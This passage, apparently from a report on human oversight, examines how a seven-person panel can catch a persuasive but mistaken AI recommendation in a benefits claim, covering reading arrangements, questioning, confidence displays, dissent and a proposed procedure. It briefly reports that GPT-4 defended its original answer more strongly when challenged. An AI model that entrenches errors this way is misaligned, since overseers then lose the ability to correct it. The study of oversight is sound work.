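A panel would need the translator to be faithful as well as clear. A faithful translation of the mistaken refusal would still recommend refusal, but it would make the gap in the week count easier to see. A translator that hid the gap would make the explanation more persuasive and the mistake harder to catch. Even a faithful translator couldn't show the excluded weeks if the original solution never mentioned them.

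Splitting an explanation into separate claims probably helps individual readers when each claim is quick to check, as the maze experiments suggested. Mock jurors with checklists did better on some tests of DNA evidence, but not consistently. Groups in Schmude and colleagues' study often struggled to find the right sheet, so breaking an explanation into 36 parts can make the important part easier to miss.

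### Reading the same file or different parts

A group needs some shared reading to settle a disagreement, because members can't easily judge a claim about a document they haven't seen. But people who read the same material in the same way tend to miss the same things. Dividing up the documents makes members' knowledge more varied and gives each person more time per document, but each discovery then depends on one person noticing it.

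Suppose the file has seven documents, each member has 21 minutes, and only the payroll record shows the sick pay. If everyone reads everything, each member spends three minutes on the payroll record and might have a 20% chance of noticing the problem. If each member studies one document, the person with the payroll record might have a 60% chance.

If the members' errors are unrelated, shared reading is better, with a 79% chance that at least one person notices. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that chance falls to 42%, and dividing the file is better. The two methods do equally well at a correlation of about 0.2. These probabilities are invented, but they show why it would be worth measuring how correlated panel members' errors are.

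A reasonable compromise is for everyone to read the rule and a one-page account of the claim, and for two members to study each longer document. The chair would announce who had read what, and the originals would stay on the table so that anyone could check what another member had found. One participant in Schmude and colleagues' study disliked dividing up the sheets because reading only a part was "not enough". Nobody seems to have compared how well these arrangements help groups catch AI errors.

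An AI could also write a different explanation for each member. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems* (2025), which concerns shared choices such as restaurants, distinguishes explanations for the whole group from personalised ones that other members often can't see. Private explanations would be risky for the benefits panel, since members might argue without realising they had read different accounts. Versions in simpler language would be fine if they contained the same facts and everyone could see them.

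### Questioning the AI together

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports that most explanations in this field are still static. *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) proposes, but does not test, a conversational system that would help a whole group understand its options and the reasons for a recommendation.

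There is little reason to expect more conversation to help by itself. Judges who could question AI debaters did no better than judges who read the transcript, and when consultants pushed back against GPT-4, it defended its original answer more strongly. Panel members should therefore ask specific factual questions, such as "Which paid weeks did you leave out, and under which rule?", rather than "Are you sure?", which will probably get them another fluent argument.

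Members could write their questions before the group talks, so that the first speaker doesn't decide what everyone asks about. They could also put an important question to the AI in two separate sessions and compare the answers. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but even matching answers may contain the same mistake. Both ideas are untested.

### What "95%" should mean

Evidence on showing the AI's confidence is mixed. In the small experiments described earlier, showing a probability helped people recover from the AI's mistakes more than a written explanation did on visual puzzles, but less on logic questions. If the benefits system gives a probability, it should also report how often it has been right on similar claims, ideally those involving sick pay. Members should rate their own confidence before they see the system's.

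*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment that compares explanations of an AI's uncertainty with explanations of its verdict. The experiment has a useful form of ballot, on which participants report what they relied on for each decision: the AI's verdict, its certainty, its explanation, the evidence, their own knowledge or something else. They can also choose to do more research.

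Unlike a simple vote, such a ballot on the benefits panel would distinguish five people who had each counted the weeks from five who had trusted the 95%. But people don't always know what influenced them, so the chair should use these answers to decide what to discuss rather than to weight votes.

### Keeping dissent on record

A panel could let doubtful members send their objections through an AI, but one experiment suggests this can backfire. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formed 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". They told the juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluations. The groups spent 20 minutes on choices such as whom to promote, and the instructions led juniors to prefer a different option from the seniors.

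In some discussions, a chatbot regularly raised counterarguments. In others, the junior member could also send it private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. Junior members rated their overall experience at 4.9 out of 7 with the counterarguments, 3.8 with no chatbot and 2.9 when the chatbot relayed their objections. They also felt less safe disagreeing when it relayed their objections. Some senior members dismissed the chatbot's messages because they came from a machine.

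Groups chose the seniors' preferred option about 80% of the time. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether more dissent would have improved decisions. Only 12 juniors used each version of the chatbot.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) suggests that an AI devil's advocate may help a group in moderation but overload people and sour the discussion if it objects too much. This is a hypothesis, and the paper doesn't establish how much objection is too much.

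For a benefits panel, it seems safer to collect objections in members' own words and have the chair read them out without names. The others would know that someone in the room had raised each one. The written record should keep objections that members later drop, along with their reasons for dropping them. If a member remembers a sick-pay rule but gives in after ten minutes, an official could still see what she had noticed.

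### A proposed procedure for seven people

The proposed procedure below combines these choices. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the times are estimates for a short file like the benefit claim.

| Step | Minutes per person | Person-minutes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the rule and records, then vote privately | 8 | 56 | Good for individuals, indirect for groups |
| 2. Read the AI's case and a counter-case | 4 | 28 | Mixed, mostly from individuals |
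| 3. Vote privately again, with confidence and reasons | 2 | 14 | Untested as a way to choose what to discuss |
| 4. Discuss only the disputed points | 10 | 70 | Untested in this form |
| 5. Cast a final private vote | 1 | 7 | Used in experiments, but not tested separately |
| 6. Send strong dissent to an expert | 20, for one expert | 20 | Untested |

In step 1, members see the payroll record and the rules but not the recommendation, and each writes down how many weeks they think count. In step 2, they read the system's case for refusal and another AI's case for granting the claim. Each case is at most 150 words long, and every statement in it links to a document. Members know that the other AI must argue for granting the claim even if it would recommend refusal.

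After the second vote, the chair lists the points on which members differ, such as "24 weeks or 27?" Whoever raised a point shows the others the relevant page. Members may ask the AI factual questions, and they don't have to reach agreement. If all the votes agree and nobody has raised a doubt, the panel skips steps 4 and 5.

After the final vote, the majority decides unless a member strongly dissents, meaning that she opposes the majority with at least 75% confidence and can name the document or rule behind her objection. One such dissent sends the file to an expert, who sees the whole record of votes and reasons. The 75% threshold is arbitrary, and the authority would have to adjust it using cases with known answers.

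This rule should produce fewer false alarms than referring every file that draws even one objection. Suppose, as before, that each member would object to 40% of persuasive errors and 20% of correct recommendations. Suppose that half of the sound objections, but only a quarter of the mistaken ones, count as strong dissent. If members' errors were unrelated, the panel would refer 79% of persuasive errors and 30% of correct recommendations. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would refer 42% of persuasive errors and 12% of correct recommendations.

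The second pair of figures is only slightly better than one reader's 40% and 20%, before counting any benefit from discussion. If members' errors overlap that much, seven people will do little better than one. This is the main reason members work from the records in step 1, before the same explanation has influenced them all.

A file that goes through the first five steps takes 175 person-minutes, plus 20 if it goes to an expert. If half of the files need discussion and one in ten contains a persuasive error, the average is about 140 person-minutes, including referrals. An official who knows the rules could check each file in 20 minutes, so the panel takes about seven times as many person-minutes.

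An authority with enough officials should therefore let them check the benefit claims. It could still use panels on a sample of files to learn whether its explanations mislead people. Panels would make more sense for AI outputs that no available specialist can check quickly, but step 6 would then be harder too. The "expert" might just be someone who has a few days and access to the original records.
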